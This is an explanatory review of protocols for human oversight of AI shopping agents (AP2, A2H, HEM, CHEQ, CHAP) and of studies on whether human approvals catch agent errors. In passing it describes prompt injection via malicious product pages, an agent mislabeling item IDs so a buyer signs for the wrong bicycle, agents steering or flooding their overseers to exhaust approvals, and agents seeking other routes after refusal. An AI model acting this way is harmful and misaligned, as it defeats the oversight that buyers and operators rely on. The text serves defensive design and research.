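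Supporters can also point out that the merchant and the credential provider enforce the limits, not the agent. They compare each order with what the buyer signed, even if the agent misunderstands her or a malicious web page misleads it. This check is the same for the hundredth order as for the first. The signed limits are also evidence if she later disputes a purchase.

This is a strong case for purchases that the buyer can describe exactly and makes often. But it assumes that she reads a list of limits more carefully than she would a final order, and AP2's documentation offers no evidence of that. Demand is also uncertain. According to Mastercard, only one in ten people are willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously.

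### What a list of limits leaves out

Buyers may want things that no available constraint can express. In another of AP2's examples, somebody wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Version 0.2 can enforce the price limit, but it has no constraint for "close to the main stage". The agent would have to list acceptable seats by their IDs, perhaps before the tickets have been assigned any. Under Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, machines enforce limits such as the amount and the merchant, while a product's name, brand, colour and size are explicitly for information only.

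Item IDs can cover some of these details, because a shop usually gives each size its own ID. The bicycle mandate excludes the 58 cm frame this way. However, the agent drafts the mandate, and the merchant's check compares only the IDs. If the agent attached the title "54 cm" to the ID of the 58 cm frame, the buyer would see the size she wanted, but the agent would order the wrong bicycle. A trusted surface could look up each ID in the shop's catalogue before asking her to sign, but AP2 doesn't require this.

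Defenders of mandates reply that the list of constraints can grow, since anyone may define a new one by giving it a unique name, a data format and a rule for evaluating it. They also argue that limits don't have to produce the best purchase. AP2 is designed to keep the worst case within bounds even if an agent chooses badly.

The second reply is fair about money, but it leaves the quality of the choice to the agent. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (Sfiris, 2026) cites audits in which shopping agents' choices changed with a product's position on the page and with the platform's endorsements. It also cites experiments in which malicious product content misled AP2-style agents despite the cryptographic protections.

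The buyer therefore faces a trade-off when she writes the mandate. If she lists one exact bicycle at one shop, little can go wrong, but she has done most of the shopping herself and saves only the last click. If she allows any bicycle under $650, she saves a lot of work but approves hundreds of bicycles she wouldn't want. Advance authorisation works best when the buyer can easily write a short list of what she would accept, as with printer ink or a repeat grocery order, and less well when she is buying her first bicycle.

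### Prices and stock that change after signing

A mandate can remain valid after the offer behind it is no longer available. The shop may have sold its last 54 cm frame, or a promotion may have ended. AP2 catches some of these cases because the merchant must compare the closed mandate with the latest version of the checkout. If the price has changed since the agent signed, the hashes differ and the order fails. If the new price is still within the buyer's limits, the agent can sign again after receiving the rejection receipt.

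The comparison helps only if the merchant's checkout is up to date. Sfiris argues that AP2 settles whether the agent has authority but leaves the merchant to decide whether that authority can be used under current conditions. His proposed system records the facts behind each decision, such as price, stock and return policy, and compares them with the current facts just before the order goes through.

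Sfiris tested the system on eight invented shopping scenarios. In seven, the system first allowed an action, and then something changed, such as the price, the stock or the buyer's spending authority. It blocked all seven actions until it had made a fresh decision. When he switched off individual safeguards, the failures he had predicted appeared. The tests show that the checks work as designed in his own software, but they did not measure how often real shops sign outdated offers or how much the extra checks would slow them down.

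If an offer is outdated and the order fails, the buyer is mostly just inconvenienced. It is worse if the shop takes her money and then finds it has no bicycle. Her mandate was valid and the agent obeyed it, so she depends on the merchant for a refund, as in any other online purchase.

### Withdrawing a mandate

On Tuesday, a friend offers the buyer a good used bicycle, and she no longer wants a new one. If her mandate runs until Friday, she has to stop the agent before it orders. AP2 recommends but does not require that agents give people a way to manage their active mandates, and it says that time limits and notifications help keep people in control. Cancelling still depends on the company that runs the agent. If that company's app is down or the agent ignores the change, the merchant still receives a mandate that looks valid.

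A mandate that lasts an hour leaves the buyer little time to change their mind, but it is too short for the purchases where advance authorisation is most useful, such as those that wait for a price to fall or repeat every month. Under Verifiable Intent, a buyer's limits can stand for 30 days, which leaves much more time for a change of mind.

A better solution would let the merchant or the credential provider check whether a mandate is still in force. *SD-JWT VC* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, describes the type of credential that AP2 uses and allows a verifier to get revocation information from a separate status provider. This check is optional, and AP2's own verification steps don't mention it.

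Blackburn and colleagues allow payment only if the grant of authority is still valid. They distinguish the record of a grant, which never changes, from its current validity, which somebody has to check at the time of the transaction. Their examples come mainly from companies, such as a finance director holding a delegation that the firm has since amended, but someone buying a used bicycle has the same problem.

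A live check adds a step to each payment and fails when the status service is unavailable. ChainIT's design therefore adjusts the check to the payment's risk, which depends on factors such as its value, the payee's history and whether it can be reversed. A low-risk payment can use a recent copy of the status, while a high-risk one may need a live check. A $9 order for inner tubes might go through a few minutes after the buyer withdrew her permission, but the order for the $620 bicycle would be stopped.

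## Giving people a standing role and defined powers

A buyer who changes her mind after signing a mandate needs somewhere to send her new instruction and a recipient that must follow it. Supporters of a standing human role want to provide both, but most of their designs concentrate on one. Some make people reachable, so that an agent can find the right person and understand the reply. Others give people authority, so that the software must stop until somebody decides. Either can exist without the other. An agent may text the buyer about every step but give her no way to stop it, and an overseer with full power to halt an agent may be unavailable when needed.

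### Messages through a gateway

Twilio sells software that businesses use to text, call and email their customers. In February 2026 it released an open protocol, A2H ("agent-to-human"). *Introducing A2H* (2026) defines five types of message, which cover most of what the bicycle order would need.

| Message | Purpose | In the bicycle order |
|---|---|---|
| INFORM | Give notice, with no reply needed | The bicycle has shipped |
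| COLLECT | Ask for information | Which delivery window suits? |
| AUTHORIZE | Ask for approval, with proof of identity | May the agent buy this model for $620? |
| ESCALATE | Hand over to human support | Somebody needs to look at the bent wheel |
| RESULT | Report the outcome | The refund has gone through |

The agent sends each message to a gateway. The gateway chooses a channel, delivers the message, tries another channel if the first one fails, and collects proof of the reply, so developers don't have to write separate code for texts, WhatsApp, email and phone calls. The agent waits for an answer to COLLECT and AUTHORIZE but carries on after INFORM.

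In Twilio's sample AUTHORIZE message, an agent asks by text to book a $450 flight from San Francisco to New York. The text ends "Reply YES to approve", but the request also requires a passkey and expires after five minutes. In the demonstration Twilio published with the protocol, the person opens a link and approves with the passkey on her device, and the gateway returns a signed response. The signature ties her consent to that request, and the link works only once, so nobody can reuse her approval for another flight.

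The bicycle buyer could choose Thursday morning and approve the $620 in the same way. But as with a mandate, her signed approval would satisfy the $500 review only if the merchant agreed to accept it. Five minutes is also a short time for someone in a meeting to respond, and Twilio's announcement doesn't specify what the agent should do when the request expires.

Version 1.0 of A2H does not let the buyer take back an answer. Twilio raises the problem ("What if you change your mind after approving?") but defers it until it has feedback from real use. Its roadmap places standing approvals and revocation in version 1.2 or later. Version 2.0 would add delegation to another person, limits on what an agent may do, and approvals that need several people. AP2's open mandates are already a form of standing approval, so for now AP2 could carry the buyer's limits and A2H could contact her when an order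 fell outside them.

### A directory of people

In the same month, Liang and colleagues gave the same name to a separate protocol that starts one step earlier, with finding the right person. Each person's entry in the register is called a Human Card. An agent that needs a code review searches for anyone who has that skill and is available now. It then sends that person a packet with the reason for the request, what has happened so far, and what it needs.

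Only three things trigger a request: confidence below a set threshold, an irreversible action such as transferring funds, and a loop or an exhausted step limit. Liang and colleagues keep the list short because they think contact with people "must be minimized to avoid cognitive overload".

The request then takes one of four forms. A permission request stops the agent completely until the person allows or denies the action. A clarification asks them to choose between options, and a solicitation asks for missing information such as a file or a password. Both pause only the work that depends on the answer. A notification doesn't pause anything. For a long wait, the agent can save its state, shut down, and resume when the reply arrives, which avoids paying for an idle program.

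The only test is a staged repair. An agent running on GPT-4 finds a memory leak in a service and looks up Bob, an engineer with the right skills. It can't tell which of two configuration files is live, and its confidence is below the threshold of 0.8, so it sends Bob a Slack message with two buttons. Bob picks the production file and later approves the restart. The case shows that the protocol's parts work together. Liang and colleagues conclude that it "confirms" the protocol's value, but they ran it once and measured neither errors nor delays. They also didn't run the conventional agent they compare it with. They only say that it would guess or stall.

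In a purchase, such a directory would be more useful for finding the merchant's staff than for finding the buyer. An agent does not need to search for the buyer by skill, since only she can say whether she wants the bicycle. But a shop might have three employees who can release a held order, with only one of them on duty. The search returns only people who are available, and Liang and colleagues provide no fallback for when it returns nobody.

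A directory that helps honest agents find people will also help dishonest ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, discusses RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents can post paid tasks for people. A study of 303 tasks on the site traced about a third to automated channels, and the tasks included credential fraud and impersonation. The study covered one site at one moment, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

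Okutomi (2026), in *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols*, is more careful about how agents find people. His draft excludes people from ordinary agent searches. Somebody who wants to be found opts in separately, and her consent covers one requester, one purpose, one channel and a limited period. The search gives the agent a code that stands for her, without her name or address. If she approves contact, the agent gets a link, which she can revoke, to a relay that passes messages on. For a bicycle buyer, this is better than an entry with her email address and current availability.

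### Slow replies

People reply late, reply twice, change their answers or hand the question to somebody else. Okutomi argues that software shouldn't treat all this as one call that either succeeds or fails. He separates a person's responsibility for a task from the program that carries it out. Under his rules, a slow reply is not by itself a failure of either.

The distinction would matter for the delivery window. A UCP checkout expires after six hours by default. If the buyer answers after seven hours, her answer is still valid and the agent can use it in a new checkout. Suppose she picks Thursday and later changes it to Friday. Okutomi's draft keeps both replies on record, with the second marked as a correction of the first. If the agent has already placed the order for Thursday, her correction doesn't change the order, and somebody has to request the change as a new operation with fresh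 authorisation.

A machine's failure to respond needs different treatment. Okutomi's draft requires the agent to find out what happened to a payment before trying again, which is similar to AP2's rule against double orders.

Two widely used protocols already let a task wait for more input. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 for passing tasks between agents, and Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with tools and data. As Zhu and Cai describe them, an A2A task can enter an `input-required` state and continue under the same identifier once the missing information arrives. Under MCP, a tool's server can request structured input mid-call. The application controls how the question is displayed, and the user can accept, reject or cancel. MCP's July 2026 revision extended this to servers that store no session data between messages.

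Both protocols treat waiting for input as an ordinary stage of the work, whereas UCP reports the $500 review as an error. But neither ensures that a suitable person answers. In A2A, another agent usually supplies the input, and it may fill in the delivery window from the buyer's calendar or guess. Zhu and Cai conclude that passing work from agents to people is "an escalation pattern, not a settled protocol".

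### What triggers the Human Escalation Mechanism

The designs so far help an agent ask for human input, but Sato's Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) forces it to wait for a controller's decision. The agent can't change the bicycle order directly, so it submits each change to the controller with a statement of its goal, reasoning and confidence. The controller checks the change against rules written in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, and then permits it, refuses it or brings in a person.

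HEM has ten triggers. A rule may require a person, as the $500 review does, or the agent may declare that it needs one. A preset threshold may be reached, for instance when the total comes within $10 of the buyer's limit. The wider task may have ended while the agent was still working on it, or the laws of two countries may conflict. Two triggers apply when the agent comes across evidence of grave harm or illegal activity. The other three apply when the agent's own working budget is too small for the job, nearly used up or gone.

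For triggers concerning harm, illegality and budgets, the controller may not rely on the agent to report uncertainty. This is one of HEM's main advantages over the protocol from Liang and colleagues, because an agent that is confidently wrong never crosses a confidence threshold. Sato still welcomes an agent's doubts, and the June version of the draft describes declared uncertainty as "a first-class agent capability, not a failure mode", which is close to what Pan asks of escalation in general.

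HEM also requires confirmation for some actions that the rules would otherwise permit. By default, the controller asks a person to confirm once an agent has retried the same action, such as a checkout, more than three times, and it includes the outcome of every attempt. The controller also steps in when an agent departs from its declared action, such as by changing the delivery address after declaring that it would place the order.

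Only medicine, aviation and nuclear operations always need human review. For a shop, the operator decides which purchases need human review. If no rule covers bicycles and no threshold or other trigger applies, HEM lets the agent order a bicycle without asking anybody.

### The pending order and the six decisions

When a trigger fires, the order becomes pending and the controller rejects every change the agent submits, even one the rules and the mandate would allow. The agent can still read the order and plan its next steps. However, the pending state doesn't bind the merchant, so the shop can sell its last 54 cm frame to somebody else while the buyer decides.

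The controller sends a signed request to the first person on an ordered list that the agent can't see. The request states what the agent was trying to do, how confident it was, and what it could do next if the person approved. If there are several options, the controller lists between two and five in random or alphabetical order and states their consequences plainly. It may write that an action will delete a booking, but not that it will "unfortunately" do so. These wording rules guard against an agent that tries to steer the person checking it.

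She can then choose among six decisions.

| Decision | Effect | In the bicycle order |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The action goes ahead if the rules also permit it | Buy at $620 |
| Approve with constraints | The same, with added conditions that can expire | Buy, but only if the total stays under $650 |
| Redirect | The agent takes a different action that she names | Save the basket and keep looking |
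| Terminate | The session closes and the agent's mandate ends | She has bought a used bicycle |
| Defer | She gets more time, once per request | She will decide after her meeting |
| Approve with payment | The agent gets a larger working budget | She pays for a longer search |

The last decision applies only to the three budget triggers. In Sato's example, an agent has 45,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) left for a job that needs 95,000. The controller offers to stop after the research stage, sell the user more capacity, or wait seven hours until the budget resets.

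Refusing should be the easiest thing for a shopper to do, but the list has no plain "no". Sato adds a "deny" decision for confirmations and clarifications before an action, but notes that it is still unsettled whether this should be a separate decision type. In other cases, a shopper who doesn't want this bicycle has to redirect the agent or close the session, and closing it requires a written reason.

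Her approval also can't override the written rules, so a purchase that company policy forbids stays forbidden even if she approves it. Sato wants to keep whether an action is sensible separate from whether it is permitted. This suits an employee who spends a firm's money, but a private buyer who set the rules herself would have to change a rule before she could approve a purchase it forbids.

### When nobody answers

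Each person on the list has a time limit of at least one minute. Suppose the buyer has ten minutes and a second household member has another ten. The buyer gets the request at 10:00. Under the default settings, the controller reminds her at 10:05. At 10:10 her time runs out, and the controller must notify the household member within 30 seconds. If the first message never reaches the buyer's phone, the controller moves on to the household member immediately. If neither has replied by about 10:20, the order is suspended until somebody restores it by hand, unless the operator has chosen in advance to close the session instead.

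HEM allows approval by silence only for low-value actions that the rules permit and the operator has configured to go ahead if the person doesn't respond in time. Silence never counts as approval for actions classed as high-value or in cases where a rule required a person, so an unanswered request about the $500 review can't lead to a purchase.

The draft leaves a larger gap when an order involves several companies. Sato lists as an open question whether one organisation's controller would honour a review that another organisation requires, and how it would verify the resulting decision. The bicycle order passes through a platform, a merchant, a processor and a bank. Unless they agree on both points, HEM protects the order only within the system of the organisation that runs the controller.

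### The rule on approval fatigue

People who approve many requests tend to look at each one less carefully, and HEM is designed to detect this. In Sato's example, a procurement agent sends a manager 47 confirmation requests in 90 minutes. By the 40th approval, the manager's response time has dropped from 45 seconds to under three. The controller stops accepting approvals from the manager for 30 minutes and then presents the waiting requests again.

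The controller makes this decision with a readiness score between 0 and 1. With the default weights, the formula is

score = 0.25L + 0.20V + 0.20R + 0.20S + 0.15E

Each letter stands for a value between 0 and 1. L falls as the person answers faster than usual, and V falls as the decisions become identical. R is the share of recommended written explanations that the person supplied. S falls as the session gets longer, and E falls with signs of emotional strain. The rest period starts if the score drops below 0.40 and a second warning sign appears, such as three approvals in a row that each took under ten seconds.

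The defaults react slowly to some kinds of rubber-stamping. Suppose a manager has approved the last ten requests in two seconds each, so L and V are both zero, but shows no signs of strain and has no explanations missing, as will be the case if the system recommended none. Early in the session the score is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.55, well above the floor of 0.40. It drops below the floor only when S is under 0.25, after about four-fifths of the maximum session length. An operator can raise the floor to 0.60, which would catch this manager at once but would also interrupt more people who are paying attention.

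A second rule guards against a hostile agent that floods someone with trivial requests to force a rest period and block the approvals that matter. If more than 40% of the requests behind a low score came from a single agent session within 15 minutes, the controller raises an alarm instead of imposing the rest. But a private buyer may have only one shopping agent, so a burst of careless approvals would look like an attack and she could go on approving. Sato also requires a second person on the list wherever the fatigue rule is active, and a buyer who lives alone may not have one.

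Sato doesn't report any trials of the score, its weights or the 30-minute rest. The proposal is a sensible first attempt at a real problem, but its numbers are guesses until someone tests them on people.

### Confirmation at the merchant's end

*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) takes the narrower approach of inserting a confirmation step that the AI model can't influence. It starts with the example of a traveller who discusses business class and economy with an agent at length and then says "go ahead and book it". The agent misunderstands and books a business-class seat that the traveller can't afford.

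For the bicycle, the agent would send the order to the shop's server. The server detects that the order comes from an agent, applies a rule that agents' orders over $500 need confirmation, and holds the order. It returns a web address where the buyer logs in to a confirmation service. There she sees the item, price and date that the shop has signed, and accepts or rejects the order. If she accepts, the service adds its own signature and sends the record to the shop. The agent receives the result afterwards.

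Sato contrasts the two designs by calling CHEQ confirmation "a choice the agent makes", but in CHEQ's own text the merchant's server applies the confirmation rule whether or not the agent would have asked. The buyer may be able to set this rule on the merchant's site, for example to require confirmation for any flight over $100. The designs actually differ in that CHEQ offers only two answers and doesn't freeze other changes while the buyer decides. Sato sees the two as compatible, since a HEM controller could use CHEQ to deliver its requests.

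In retail, CHEQ places the check better than HEM does, because the shop can keep the bicycle until it receives a signed confirmation. A HEM controller can stop an agent only if the agent's changes go through it, and the company that runs the agent has to set this up. With CHEQ, the buyer can also type her address or account number directly into the confirmation page, so the agent never sees it.

### Who can start the contact

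In nearly all of these designs, the person waits for a message. HEM explicitly allows only the controller to make a session pending, so the bicycle buyer who finds a used bicycle on Tuesday can't open an escalation to cancel the order, although she could terminate it at once if a request arrived. There is an indirect route, because the controller has to bring in a person if somebody suspends or abandons the wider task. The HEM draft doesn't specify who may suspend or abandon the task, or how.

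Shahid, Suttie and Black's *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) puts people and agents in a shared workspace with a common task list and a permanent log. An optional set of controls lets a person with the right authority pause, resume, cancel, replace or roll back work without waiting for the agent to ask.

The main example for CHAP is close to retail. A supervisor gives a refund case to an agent, which checks the order history, drafts a reply and proposes a goodwill credit. The credit is over a limit, so a reviewer looks at it, rewrites part of the reply and changes the amount. The new amount is over a second limit, so another reviewer has to agree before an agent issues the credit. CHAP records the reviewer's edit as a list of changes with a reason. It can also record whether the reviewer improved the wording of the agent's decision or replaced the decision.

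CHAP also lets a participant abstain, and logs this separately from silence, a timeout or a failure. If a shop assistant replies "I shouldn't decide this", the agent can ask somebody else instead of repeating the question.

| Design | Who starts the contact | What a person can do unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Twilio's A2H 1.0 | Agent | Nothing yet; revocation is on the roadmap |
| A2H from Liang and colleagues | Agent | Change her availability |
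| CHEQ | Merchant's server | Set confirmation rules in advance, if the merchant offers this |
| HEM | Controller | Set rules and thresholds in advance, if the operator allows it |
| Okutomi's draft | Agent or person | Correct an answer, withdraw it, or request a pause, cancellation or takeover |
| CHAP | Any participant with authority | Assign, pause, cancel or roll back work |

CHAP suits the merchant's staff and overseers better than buyers. A shopper would have to join a workspace with the shop, or use an app that connected her to one, just to buy a bicycle. And rolling back the workspace wouldn't return money that had already left her account.

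### Status and adoption

HEM, CHEQ and Okutomi's overlay are Internet-Drafts, not established standards. An individual can post an Internet-Draft without the IETF's endorsement, and the draft lapses after six months. Sato's draft isn't attached to any IETF stream. CHEQ, by Rosenberg and colleagues, lapsed in April 2026. In July, two of its three authors, Rosenberg and Jennings (2026), posted *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, which is also an individual draft.

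HEM's text has changed quickly. One version had placeholders in place of the six decisions and the timeout rules, and the next version restored the missing text. The current draft, dated 5 September 2026, mentions a reference implementation and a use case at Sato's own booking company, MyAuberge, but no outside adopter. Okutomi calls his draft intentionally incomplete. In August 2026, his public code could record questions and answers, but the parts for pausing and cancelling an action were still in development.

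Twilio has a working demonstration and a large customer base. In Techstrong TV's *Standardizing the “Agent-to-Human” Connection*, Zachary Hanif, Twilio's head of AI and data, says the company is adopting the protocol and looking for partners, but that the specification is in its "very early days". CHAP has two implementations, in TypeScript and Python, that pass the same tests. Shahid and colleagues consider it ready for experiments and early pilots, and advise anyone who needs stability to wait for version 1.0.

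### The case for a standing role

One reason to give people a standing role is that software can't skip a person whose decision the system enforces. A shopping agent that has taken instructions from a malicious product page won't report that it needs help, but a controller outside the agent still applies the $500 rule. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) makes a similar argument for companies. Its design checks an agent at seven points in its work and can pause it, narrow its permissions or escalate to a person, among other responses. In the reference implementation, each automated decision took a few millionths of a second, so any real delay comes from waiting for the person.

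AP2 also enforces its limits outside the agent, with no person present. A person is useful only when those limits don't settle whether a purchase should go ahead. A $620 bicycle from an approved shop may meet every signed condition and still have reviews complaining about the brakes. The buyer would want to know, but a list of allowed items and prices won't stop the order. HEM would stop it only if somebody had written a rule for such cases or the agent had raised the problem.

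Accountability is a stronger argument. Hanif compares an agent to somebody who borrows your credit card and calls before doing anything ambiguous, which leaves a record of which decisions were yours. HEM and CHAP record who decided and when, and for some decisions also why. In HEM, however, the person's signature covers the request's number, the decision and the time, but not the bicycle or its price. Anyone who wants to prove that she approved this purchase must also check the controller's signature on the original request. The controller checks that a required explanation exists, but not whether it makes sense.

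People can also handle requests that a form's designers didn't anticipate. Suppose the buyer's lift is too small for a boxed bicycle, and she wants the shop to assemble it and hold it for her brother. She can't ask for this through a menu of delivery windows, but a shop assistant could agree to it in a minute. HEM is less helpful here because "redirect" has to name an action that the policy system already recognises. Twilio's ESCALATE message, which connects the buyer with a member of staff, would help her more if someone is there to answer.

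Zhu and Cai treat human involvement as a control channel "with its own failure modes", though they don't dispute that people should be involved. Requests can come too often, be too technical, or arrive after the decision that mattered. People get used to them, misjudge the risk, or accept a recommendation because the agent sounded confident. If the agent asks about everything, that also removes much of the reason for having one. They warn against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

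This is a serious problem for designs that rely on compulsory approvals. HEM includes measures against several of these failures, including neutral wording and the fatigue rule, but there is no evidence yet that they work. The criticism applies less to a route that the person opens herself. The buyer with the used bicycle already knows what she wants, so the danger isn't that she will misread a prompt because she is tired or rushed. She needs a cancel message that the agent's operator or the merchant has to obey, which is much simpler to build than HEM. But this route doesn't help a buyer who hasn't noticed that the agent is about to order the wrong frame.

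## Whether a person's approval catches errors

All three positions depend on the buyer noticing errors in what she approves, whether that is an order, a list of limits or an agent's request. Suppose the agent has put the 58 cm frame in the basket by mistake, and the screen shows a bicycle, a shop and a total of $620. How often would she stop the order?

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, whose agents ask for permission many times a day. The studies of shopping and payments are smaller and use simulated purchases.

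### Approval rates and planted errors

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of these requests, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that the figure had risen to 97%.

Many users eventually stop answering the requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites another Anthropic study, in which new users let the software approve everything in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the time they had run 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual, so they may still have been paying attention, but to something other than the requests.

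A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they don't agree to everything. To measure scrutiny, researchers have to plant errors and count how many of them people catch.

Anthropic tested whether a person's approval catches errors in a study of 1,053 paid software testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

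Anthropic sells the automatic reviewer it compared with these testers. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and somebody spending her own $620 would probably check more carefully. Low stakes don't explain the decline during a session, though, because the stakes were low from the start. Fatigue might not explain all of it either, because the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

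People also miss errors when they have time to look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with basic programming skills to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a subtle error that passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5.

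An "Are you sure?" prompt would therefore have helped little. The participants who found the errors spent nearly twice as long on the task, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. They could also run the code to see whether it worked, but a bicycle buyer can't ride the bicycle before approving the purchase.

### Tests with purchases and payments

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including the purchases of $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. Of the 34 people whose approval was needed for every action, 12 let the agent buy the insurance and 11 let it buy the pass. This group blocked about 60% of the unrequested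 actions.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might want insurance she hadn't thought to request. But about a third of the group agreed to each purchase because the agent proposed it, and a shop that could influence the agent could exploit this.

Another 35 people set rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 rules about money. When the agent asked, 19 of 31 people approved the insurance, and 19 of 31 approved the pass. The group as a whole blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

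It isn't clear why this group did worse. Yan added some of its members later without random assignment, but the result was similar in the original random sample. People who had set a rule may have felt that the checking was already done. They also saw only the actions they had marked "ask", so the two groups' approval rates aren't strictly comparable.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) comes closer to ordinary banking. Its 248 participants used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation, including a $12,000 credit card repayment and a currency exchange. Some let the agent work alone. Others could edit its plan, approve or correct each step, or do both. The result was right in 54% of tasks when the agent worked alone and in 56% when people did both. For the card repayment, the figures were 78% and 75%.

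The currency task showed that approving one step at a time can miss an omitted action. The agent's plan put two transactions into a single step, so the agent carried out only one. Nobody who could only review the steps got the right result, because no request appeared for the missing transaction. Of those who could also edit the plan, 13% got it right. People sometimes made the results worse, too. In an alarm-setting task, the agent succeeded 95% of the time alone and 82% with people involved in both stages. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so its error rates have little bearing on current products, but there is less reason to think that people have become better reviewers.

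Supervision helps in some cases. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built websites with 16 manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box or an item added to the shopping cart without the user asking. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, a web agent, attempting the other eight. They could stop the agent or let it continue. In 14 of the 16 tasks, supervisors avoided the manipulation at least as often as people working alone.

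Among people working alone, 70% avoided the extra item in the cart, compared with 100% of supervisors. But Operator had avoided this trap in an earlier test with no supervisor, so the supervisors may have had nothing to catch. The five tasks in which Operator had stopped to ask its user are a better test of human judgement. Supervisors did better than people alone on four of them, including harmful default settings, where 80% avoided the trap compared with 33% alone. They did worse on the fifth, a page that made an optional registration look compulsory, at 25% against 40%. Each condition had about ten people per task, so one person can change these figures by about ten points.

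Several supervisors looked only at what the agent had chosen. One accepted a pack of rubbish bags, then returned to the site and realised they might be too small. The bicycle buyer could easily miss a wrong frame size in the same way.

### Why scrutiny falls

This problem predates shopping agents. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. Later studies, summarised by Dissanayake and colleagues, found that reliable automation makes people monitor it less, an effect known as automation complacency. One of the 12 regular AI users Dissanayake's team interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

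Approving orders without checking them carefully is a reasonable response to rare errors. If the last forty orders were correct, a careful check of the next one will probably find nothing wrong. Better agents make this problem worse because their errors are rarer, and the best models in *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) already completed nearly all of their payment tasks correctly.

An obvious mistake restores attention, but perhaps not for long. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks contained an error that made the automatic checks fail. Participants fixed a subtle error in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

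Whether a person catches an error also depends on what they see. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use a web agent that was supposed to put a pizza in a restaurant's cart. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order and believed the agent's log, which listed three items, although the cart in the browser contained only two. In a second study, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps sounded reasonable.

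Even an accurate prompt can omit information the user needs to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had approved an action based on an uninformative prompt, which typically showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Similarly, the prompt "Order item 48213 for $620" would not help a buyer check the frame size.

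Refusing also takes more effort than agreeing. A buyer can approve a bicycle purchase with one tap, but one who refuses has to explain what is wrong, wait for another attempt and review that too. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted a way to suggest an alternative rather than just accept or reject. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. Agents also tend to look for another route after a refusal, which can lead to another request.

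Some people turn off the approval prompts. Doing so contributed to 80 of the 290 file reports, and those 80 came from users who preferred the risk to answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

### What raises detection

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the evidence on the screen matters in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine. A shopping version might be a third order of inner tubes that is cheap by itself but takes the month's spending over budget.

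They divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful. The groups saw different prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
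| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The better layout in the last row may also have helped, but its estimated effect after statistical adjustment ranged from about 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. People also became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Half of the requests were harmful, so people expected trouble far more than a shopper would.

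The log in this study came from a monitor that recorded what the agent did, not from the agent's own account. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study suggests that relying on the agent's account may make people more confident when they accept wrong results. They gave 12 people a display that listed the task's requirements, with a green tick beside each one the agent believed it had met, so the tick was wrong whenever the agent was. People judged 77% of the results correctly with this display and 73% with the ordinary one, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small study. But when they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with this display, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one.

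For the bicycle, a trusted surface could show the buyer's original request next to the shop's signed order and mark any differences. A message such as "You asked for 54 cm. This order is for 58 cm." would be hard to miss. The order's size should come from the shop's records, not the agent's description. None of these studies tested such a comparison on real orders, but it combines the features that helped in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

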